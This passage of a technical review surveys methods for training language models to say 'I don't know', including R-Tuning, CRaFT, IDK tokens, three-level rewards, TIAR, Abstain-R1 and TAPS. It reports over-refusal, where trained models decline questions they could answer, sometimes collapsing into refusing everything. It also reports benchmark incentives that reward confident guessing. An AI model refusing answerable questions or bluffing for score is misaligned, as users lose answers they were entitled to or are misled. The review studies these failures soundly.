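On ParaRel, the 13B model gave wrong answers to 5.7% of all questions, compared with 33.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the share it answered correctly also fell by 28 points, so it lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise accuracy on the questions the model answered, which rose a great deal.

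They prefer the version that appends a statement because replacing answers discards correct ones that the model could learn from, and because a model that either answers or refuses provides no way to adjust how often it refuses afterwards. To score the main version, they ranked its answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy over successive cut-offs in the ranking. LLaMA-13B scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the other five comparisons on familiar subjects, the gain was less than one point.

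A third version, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without checking the answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers compute the entropy

$$u=-\sum_j p(a_j\mid q)\ln p(a_j\mid q)$$

where $p(a_j\mid q)$ is the share of the ten replies that give answer $a_j$. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This did slightly better than the main version on ParaRel and had mixed results on MMLU. Its weakness is that ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, so a firmly held error gets "I am sure".

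### How often the model must be right

A single answer is a noisy test of whether a model knows something, so later studies sample several answers to each question. A question counts as known if the share of correct answers reaches a cut-off, and the studies replace the answers to the rest with "I don't know". Suppose a model answers ten questions ten times each and gets them right 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0 times. With a cut-off of 50%, the first six questions count as known and the last four are relabelled.

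| Cut-off | Known questions | Relabelled questions | Correct replies among known questions | Correct replies among relabelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 52 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 8 | 20 of 20 | 32 of 80 |

A model trained with the lowest cut-off learns to answer questions it gets wrong nine times in ten, while one trained with the highest learns to say "I don't know" to questions it gets right nine times in ten. The second case is masked knowledge on a small scale.

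The right cut-off depends on the cost of errors. If a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, then answering is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A cut-off of 0.5 suits a developer who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good. A cut-off of 0.1 suits one who thinks the harm is a ninth of the good, and 0.9 suits one who thinks it is nine times the good.

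Ten samples also leave some labels to chance. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so with a cut-off of 1.0, two questions the model knows equally well will often get opposite labels.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used a cut-off of 0.1 and trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, drawn from a pool with equal numbers that the model had answered correctly and incorrectly. Their simplest method, Absolute, relabels questions as in the worked example. Confidence-Verb also adds a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" to the known answers, depending on how often the model was right. Multisample includes all ten replies in the training data and replaces only the wrong ones with refusals, so the worked example would yield 52 answers and 48 refusals whatever the cut-off.

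| Method | Refused, of questions it still could not answer | Refused, of questions it used to get right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Instruction to admit ignorance | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The methods that used the share of correct replies led the model to refuse more of the questions it used to get wrong than the simple split did. Multisample led to the most of these refusals, but also to the most refusals of questions the model used to get right. Raising the cut-off in the Absolute method increased both kinds of refusal, as expected.

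Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used the strictest cut-off, 1.0, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and nearly 79,000 TriviaQA questions. By that standard, 45.1% of the test questions counted as known. After fine-tuning, the model answered 28.6% of all questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly. It refused 46.2% that counted as unknown and 19.2% that counted as known, so it refused more than two fifths of the known questions. Many of the questions that it refused as unknown may also have been ones it usually got right.

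Cheng and colleagues' main score counts both correct answers and correct refusals. Fine-tuning raised it to 74.7%, from 66.9% when the model was only instructed to admit ignorance. A model that refused everything would score 55%. They also report that a higher cut-off makes models more truthful by this measure, but it also labels more questions as unknown, which raises the score of any model that refuses a lot.

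Another version of the method avoids fixing the cut-off in advance. It combines the training sets from all ten cut-offs, adds one made up entirely of refusals, and puts a number before each question to indicate how readily the model should answer. The developer can then change the number without retraining the model. This model's main score was 75.9%. Preference training recovered more of the lost answers.

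### A token for uncertainty

Every method described so far needs a set of questions with known answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reduces that requirement with a two-stage method that improves how models express confidence using few labelled examples. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) use no questions. They add a token that stands for "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary and continue its original training on ordinary text, where the next word serves as the correct answer.

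If the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the target moves to the new token. With $\mathbf y$ for the correct token, $\mathbf e_{\text{IDK}}$ for the new one and $\hat{\mathbf y}$ for the model's predictions, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{\mathbf y},\,(1-\lambda)\mathbf y+\lambda\,\mathbf e_{\text{IDK}}\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac12\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\max}}\right)$$

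Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.2. Then $\lambda$ is one third, so two thirds of the target probability stays on "France" and one third goes to the new token. When the model's top prediction is right, $\lambda$ is zero and an extra term penalises any probability on the new token. Without that term and the factor of one half, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on the new token everywhere.

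After Mistral-7B was trained on a billion tokens, its accuracy on the TriviaQA questions it answered rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, and it still answered 52.0% of all the questions correctly. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of knowledge small, which is true of TriviaQA, but on PopQA the number of correct answers fell by more than two fifths.

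### Conflicting and stale labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, offer two explanations for over-refusal after this kind of training. (They cite Cheng and colleagues' result as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. The first figure is the share of questions labelled known, and the original model's accuracy was probably higher.)

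Their first explanation, static conflict, is that similar questions receive opposite labels. A model may answer correctly when asked where one minor architect died but not when asked about another, and its activations for the two questions may be almost the same. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues look for a known question with similar last-layer activations to each relabelled question, meaning a cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.97. Labelling by correctness alone produced many such pairs.

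A simplified case shows how the pairs could cause over-refusal. Suppose the model cannot distinguish the questions in a group, and a share $f$ of them carry refusals. If $r$ is the probability of refusing, the average loss on the choice between answering and refusing is

$$-f\log r-(1-f)\log(1-r)$$

which is lowest at $r=f$. A model that always gives its most probable reply will then refuse the entire group as soon as $f$ exceeds one half. Zhu and colleagues' training sets contained four refusals for every answer, so a group with that mixture would lose all its answers.

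The second explanation, dynamic conflict, is that the labels become outdated during fine-tuning. They record what the model could do beforehand, but fine-tuning can make it better at using its existing knowledge. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a short "rehearsal": they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly, then tested it again on the rest. The model's score rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had initially scored below 0.5.

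That figure overstates the problem. The score for MMLU is the probability of the correct option, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as an improvement even though the model still does not know the answer. On TriviaQA, where the score is the share of ten replies that are correct, only 12% of such questions improved.

R-Tuning's results also suggest that the labels become outdated during training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on new ParaRel questions from 41.5% to 66.5%, but the labels were based on the model before fine-tuning. R-Tuning-R refused 56% of the questions, close to the original model's error rate of 58.5%. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary fine-tuning included the correct answers that R-Tuning-R had replaced.

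The labels can also be wrong when a model receives documents from a search system. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that when all the documents are irrelevant, such models tend to refuse questions they could have answered. R-Tuning made this worse. Training reduced these refusals when the prompts included both helpful and irrelevant documents and the labels took account of what the model knew and what the documents contained.

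### Choosing examples by certainty and knowledge flow

Zhu and colleagues' own method, CRaFT, leaves out the training examples most likely to conflict. It measures three things for each question. Correctness, $\mu$, is the score described above. Certainty, $\sigma$, is high when the model's probability is concentrated on few options or, for open questions, when its ten replies are similar in meaning. Knowledge flow, $\Delta\mu$, is the correctness after the rehearsal minus the correctness before it.

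CRaFT first splits the questions by correctness, $\mu$, treating those above a cut-off as known and those below it as unknown. It discards the unknown questions on which the model improved during the rehearsal, since their labels would soon be out of date. It then sorts each group by certainty, keeps the most certain known questions and the least certain unknown ones, and labels only the unknown ones "I don't know". Fewer near-identical questions then receive opposite labels, because the two groups are further apart and certainty should vary more smoothly than correctness between similar questions.

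The printed algorithm also discards questions whose correctness did not change. Taken literally, this would remove every open question that the model got wrong all ten times, because the score for such a question is already zero and cannot fall. A figure caption in the same paper gives a more sensible rule, which the researchers presumably followed, of discarding only questions whose correctness improved.

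Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with labelling by correctness alone. Their score for a trained model is equivalent to

$$\text{THS}=P_c-P_w\cdot\frac{P_c^{0}}{P_w^{0}}$$

where $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the superscript 0 marks the original model. A refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs more if the original model was more accurate.

| Test and model | Labelling | Correct | Wrong | Refused | THS |
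|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | Correctness only | 44.5% | 39.6% | 15.9% | 11.3 |
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | CRaFT | 43.9% | 36.4% | 19.7% | 12.5 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | Correctness only | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B | Correctness only | 41.3% | 18.3% | 40.4% | 19.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B | CRaFT | 38.5% | 12.9% | 48.6% | 23.3 |
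| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | Correctness only | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 21.5 |

CRaFT had the higher score in all four cases and in four more on other datasets. But in seven of the eight it gave fewer correct answers and refused more often, which is surprising for a method meant to reduce over-refusal. Its scores were higher because it gave fewer wrong answers. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, CRaFT's share of correct answers was 10.6 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 12.0 points lower. The score there penalizes a wrong answer about twice as much as it rewards a correct one, which puts CRaFT well ahead. With equal weights, it would lead by only 1.4 points.

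Both filters helped Llama-3-8B on MMLU, where it scored 27.2 using only certainty and 25.0 using only knowledge flow. On TriviaQA, using only certainty lowered its score to 12.8, well below its score with labelling by correctness.

Another drawback of sorting by certainty is that CRaFT discards unknown questions that the model answers wrongly with great confidence, so the training data contains few examples of declining them. These are also the errors that users are least likely to notice.

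### Labels from the model and labels against it

Abstention labels match the model's own uncertainty, whereas nearly every label in an unlearning forget set contradicts what the model knows. Cheng and colleagues tested an intermediate case by training Llama-2-7B-Chat with labels based on what two other models knew, so some of the refusals contradicted Llama's own knowledge. Llama refused 43% of the questions it knew when trained with its own labels, 61% with labels from Mistral-7B, and 81% with labels from Baichuan2-7B. Cheng and colleagues point out that part of the increase must come from the borrowed sets containing more refusals, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the mismatch.

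Abstention training and unlearning also call for opposite behaviour when later training teaches a model the answer to a question it used to decline. An abstention-trained model should start answering the question, while an unlearned model should still not give the answer.

If a developer trains a model to refuse both for safety reasons and when it doesn't know the answer, the order of training seems to matter. According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models trained on safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy. Models trained in the reverse order learned both kinds of refusal without these losses.

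## Training abstention with rewards

Relabelled training data reflects what a model knew before fine-tuning, so it can be out of date by the time fine-tuning ends. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring replies that the model writes during training. Whether the model learns to say "I don't know" then depends on how the reward for that reply compares with the reward for a wrong answer.

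### Why scoring only correct answers teaches guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why models still make things up after years of work on the problem. Developers choose between models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing, like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score a reply with errors above "I don't know", because its ten-point scale gives an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6.

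The other half of their argument concerns the original training on text. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts in that text. They prove that if a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of them. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable.

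The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison did not reflect less knowledge.

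Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself. They tested them on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, however, it picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so that gain means little for abstention.

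The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks influence what developers release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model that abstains well when told how answers are scored may not do so in ordinary use. *TruthRL* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the incentive works during training. When the reward had only two levels, one for correct answers and one for everything else, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. Adding a third level for abstaining preserved it.

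### The break-even probability

The three-level reward gives $+1$ for a correct answer, $-1$ for a wrong one and $r$ for abstaining. Answering then earns on average

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

and is worthwhile when this exceeds $r$, that is, when

$$p>\frac{1+r}{2}$$

With $r=0$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $r=0.2$ when it is more than 60% likely. At $r=-1$ the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

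Setting $r=2t-1$ produces any desired threshold $t$. If abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$, as in the earlier rule for choosing a cut-off, the same threshold requires $c=t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 75% therefore requires a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, and the journal version corrects it.) Kalai and colleagues first proposed stating such a penalty in the prompt, but the prompts in their main experiments offered an equivalent set of rewards, with 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

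On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model's best guess is right at least a quarter of the time if its probabilities are accurate. The formula gives a threshold of 25% at $r=-0.5$, so such a model should never abstain at that setting.

### From a score to a change in the weights

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward. A reply's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also applies a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

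Suppose a model writes eight replies, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The advantages depend on $r$ as follows:

| Reply | Advantage at $r=-1$ | Advantage at $r=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |

At $r=-1$, training discourages abstentions and errors equally. At $r=0$, it encourages abstention on this question because wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

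Training on a fixed placeholder keeps reinforcing "I don't know" even if the model has since learned the answer, whereas with a reward, correct replies score higher than abstentions as soon as the model can produce them. The reward also directly makes wrong answers less likely, which the placeholder loss does only as a side effect. But a reward can only reinforce replies the model already writes occasionally, so if no reply in the sampled group is an abstention, abstaining isn't reinforced.

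Human rankings introduce a different bias. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their rankings, whether through a scoring model or DPO, may learn to sound sure. A correctness reward doesn't depend on annotators' preferences, but it needs questions whose answers a program can check. The checker is often another language model, and its mistakes become errors in the reward.

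The same reward would be useless for unlearning. A model that knows the genre of Carmen Montenegro's books would earn $+1$ for stating it.

### Varying the reward for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with different values of $r$. The researchers took four-option medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and added "I don't know" as an option. The prompt told the model to answer only if certain. Training used about 8,000 questions and testing only about 100, so differences of a few points mean little. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

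| Training | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the added option | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| $r=-0.5$ | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| $r=-0.25$ | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| $r=0$ | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| $r=0.3$ | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Abstention was zero at $r=-0.5$ and rose with the reward for abstaining, as the formula predicts. But Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% between one reward setting and the next, then reached 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors without severe loss of accuracy. Complete abstention also didn't maximize the total reward. At $r=0.3$ it earns 0.30 per question, while the Granite model trained at $r=0$ would have earned about 0.32.

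Qwen's results look better, and the paper emphasises the fall in wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. The first figure comes from the untrained model without an "I don't know" option. Adding the option without any training lowered it to 27.3%. Compared with that baseline, training at $r=0.3$ lowered both wrong and correct answers by 17 percentage points. Training at $r=0$ left the error rate unchanged and lowered correct answers by about ten points.

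Granite did not learn to abstain from rewards alone on Hendrycks MATH, a set of hard open-ended problems. The untrained model abstained on only 0.03% of these problems, even when invited to. If that rate held during training, about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention.

Jha and colleagues therefore tried supervised abstention training first. One version replaced 30% of the answers with "I don't know" at random. The other followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. Both made Granite abstain on MATH after reward training at $r=-0.5$:

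| Training on MATH | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only ($r=-0.25$) | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Random placeholders first | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning placeholders first | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

Surprisingly, random labels did better than labels based on what the model knew. Jha and colleagues attribute this to how often the models refused. About 60% of replies were "I don't know" after the R-Tuning stage, compared with about 30% after the random one. They did not test the two kinds of label at equal proportions.

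They also report that the random version halved the wrong answers and lost about ten points of accuracy compared with the untrained model. Compared with reward training alone, however, its share of correct answers was 31 points lower, and its share of wrong answers was only 8 points lower. It did worse even on the reward it was trained on, averaging about −0.11 per problem, while the model that never abstained would have averaged 0.32.

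### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) use rewards to train a model on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. One example asks for the value of $x^2+y$ but defines only $x$. A useful reply declines to answer and points out that $y$ is undefined.

The reward depends on the kind of question. For an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a correct explanation of what is missing adds 0.7. Any other reply earns 0. A small language model checks each explanation against a reference. For an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1. Every reply in the right format earns an additional point.

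This changes the threshold. Let $u$ be the probability that the question is unanswerable, $p$ the model's chance of success if it is answerable, and $h$ the expected reward for abstaining on an unanswerable question, between 0.3 and 1. Abstaining pays when

$$u>\frac{1+p}{1+p+h}$$

With $p=0.5$, the model should abstain only if it assigns at least 83% probability to the question being unanswerable, or 60% if it can explain why. When a question clearly has an answer but it is missing from the model's knowledge, a wrong guess receives a higher reward than abstaining. The reward therefore trains the model to identify defective questions but encourages it to guess when it doesn't have the answer.

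Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples and then trained it with GRPO on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. The test set had about 2,900 questions from the same sources as the worked examples, plus some from the source of the GRPO questions.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: correct explanation |
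|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Rewards only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Both, no reward for explaining | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

The model learned to explain from the worked examples, while the rewards mainly made it decline more often. The reward for explaining added only about five points to the last column. The penalty had a much larger effect, since without it the model declined over a third of the questions it should have answered.

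The finished model correctly explained 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 46.5% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, but learning to abstain limited the gain. A version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, about ten points higher.

### Adjusting the signal to the difficulty of the question

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from the three-level reward with $r=0$ and object that it gives every abstention the same reward, however hard the question. They estimate the difficulty from the group of replies. With $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong replies, the model's success rate when it tries is

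$$\hat p=\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_w}$$

and they propose $1-2\hat p$ as the reward for abstaining. It is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

Putting this value directly into the reward raises the group's average on a hard question, which shrinks the advantage of the rare correct replies. In a test, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR therefore computes the advantages with $r=0$, then adds $\lambda(1-2\hat p)$ only to the advantages of abstentions, with $\lambda=1$. In the example with two correct and four wrong replies, $\hat p$ is one third, and the advantage of "I don't know" rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

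The correction changes the strength of the signal but not the threshold between abstaining and answering, because it switches from positive to negative at $\hat p=0.5$, where the ordinary reward already switches from favouring abstention to favouring an answer. Any benefit must therefore come from faster or steadier learning.

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that models should often decline. They scored abstention with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of abstentions that were warranted and the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. They report that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but that count includes ties and categories where it won on only one of the two models. On the six datasets they present in detail, TIAR's average F1 was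 0.4 points higher than the plain three-level reward's for Llama and 0.7 points lower for Qwen. It won on 17 of all 31 datasets, just over half.

Each result comes from one training run, so chance may explain differences of this size. The tests of $\lambda$ also suggest that chance affects the results. On one dataset of questions about current facts, Llama's accuracy was 54% at $\lambda=0$, 37% at 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Pan and colleagues say a small adjustment destabilises training, but a single unlucky run at 0.3 would produce the same pattern.

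### Answer rates that barely follow the reward

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers can hardly use $r$ to make a model more cautious where errors do more harm. They used TruthRL's three-level reward to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of open factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points as $r$ went from −0.5 to 0.5. According to the formula, that change should move the threshold from 25% to 75%.

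| Share of questions answered | $r=-0.5$ | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.1% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |

In the last row, the model answered more as the reward for abstaining rose. In a finer-grained test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything at $r=-1$ but far less at $r=-0.9$, and raising $r$ further had little or no consistent effect.

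The error rates suggest that the narrow range is a problem. At $r=0.5$, answering gets more reward than abstaining only if fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong. All three models got more than 29% of their answers wrong on PopQA and more than 34% on Natural Questions, so they would have received more reward on those test questions by never answering. A narrow range could be harmless if a model either knew an answer or had almost no chance of guessing it, because thresholds of 25% and 75% would then lead to the same decisions.

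Zhang and colleagues refer to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) for the cause. A simplified case shows the idea. Let $s=1/(1+e^{-v})$ be the probability that the model answers a question, where training adjusts $v$ from its starting value $v_0$. The average reward is $s(2p-1)+(1-s)r$, and its slope is

$$s(1-s)(2p-1-r)$$

The penalty for moving away from the original model has the slope $s(1-s)(v-v_0)$. This slope and the reward's slope both contain the factor $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no push to start again from either the reward or the penalty.

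The paper's theorem covers training in which answers initially earn less reward on average than abstentions. This fits the experiments by Jha and colleagues. Before training, Granite gave more wrong answers than right ones, and it collapsed into abstention during training. Qwen, which started with twice as many right answers as wrong ones, did not. The theorem alone does not explain the partial abstention that Zhang and colleagues saw. However, the factor $s(1-s)$ also vanishes when a model always answers, so early decisions to answer or abstain may persist whatever the value of $r$.

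Abstention ranged from 0% to 100% across the reward settings Jha and colleagues tested, so the reward can have a large effect in other conditions. Their models were smaller, and multiple-choice questions leave more room for intermediate confidence. But abstention jumped from 7% to 78% between neighbouring settings, so developers wouldn't get fine control there either.

### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

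Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative called TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). The first stage gives the model a reward of $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for anything else, including "I don't know", so the model learns to answer every question as well as it can. In the second stage, a separate estimator rates each answer, and the system withholds those rated below a cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes the answer rate without retraining.

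The best estimator overall was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. Another estimator, semantic entropy, measures how much ten additional sampled answers differ in meaning.

A fair comparison has to hold the answer rate fixed, because any model makes fewer errors by answering less. Let $c$ be the share of questions answered and $r_0$ the original model's error rate when it answers everything. The error rate among the answers given is then exactly

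$$\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and the new system withholds 40 answers, 34 of them on those 50 questions. That leaves 16 errors in 60 answers, or 27%. If training also corrects three of those errors, the error rate falls to 22%.

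TruthRL's $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.3%, while semantic entropy applied to the original model, without training, reached 84.6%. Reward training had therefore taught the models to abstain about as well as an existing estimator could. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from more accurate answers, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1%.

TAPS adds that accuracy to the estimator. The table shows average error rates across the nine combinations, with the cut-off set so that each system answers as many questions as the method in its row. UCPO, another reward method, adjusts the signal for abstaining during training.

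| Compared method | Its error rate | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, $r=-0.5$ | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, $r=0$ | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, $r=0.5$ | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

TAPS leads R-Tuning and UCPO by a large margin. Its average lead over TruthRL is 1.5 points, which comes entirely from a 5.1-point lead on Qwen3-8B. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. The two methods are therefore roughly equal in quality, and the advantage of TAPS is mainly its adjustable cut-off. The comparison with R-Tuning is also a little unfair, because Zhang and colleagues use only its fixed "sure" and "unsure" labels, although its main version can rank answers by confidence.

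Accuracy training often made the model's built-in signs of confidence less reliable, especially in Llama. The probe stayed reliable because the researchers refitted it after training. Fitting a probe requires access to the model's activations and answers already marked right or wrong. TAPS also doesn't train the model to decline. The surrounding program produces the "I don't know", so anyone who runs the model alone gets a guess every time.

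## How far trained abstention carries over to new questions

Developers can train a model on only a small sample of the questions users will ask. Abstention training is robust if the model also declines unfamiliar kinds of unanswerable questions, and keeps doing so when a user rewords a question or a search system adds documents to the prompt. The model must also still answer the questions it can, since otherwise one that refuses everything would count as robust.

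Liang and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that refusals taught by fine-tuning are often templated and fail easily when a question is reworded. Refusals trained on a forget set are also vulnerable to rewording.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They grouped the unanswerable questions into six scenarios:

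| Scenario | Why a definite answer would be wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The problem leaves out a fact needed to solve it |
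| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user is asking |

A question lacks context if, for example, it asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers made such questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

Only the stale questions depend on what a particular model has learned. No model could answer the others, so they test something different from the factual ignorance that R-Tuning's labels record. A model could be good at recognizing unanswerable questions and poor at recognizing facts it hasn't learned, or the reverse.

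The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, as well as "I don't know".

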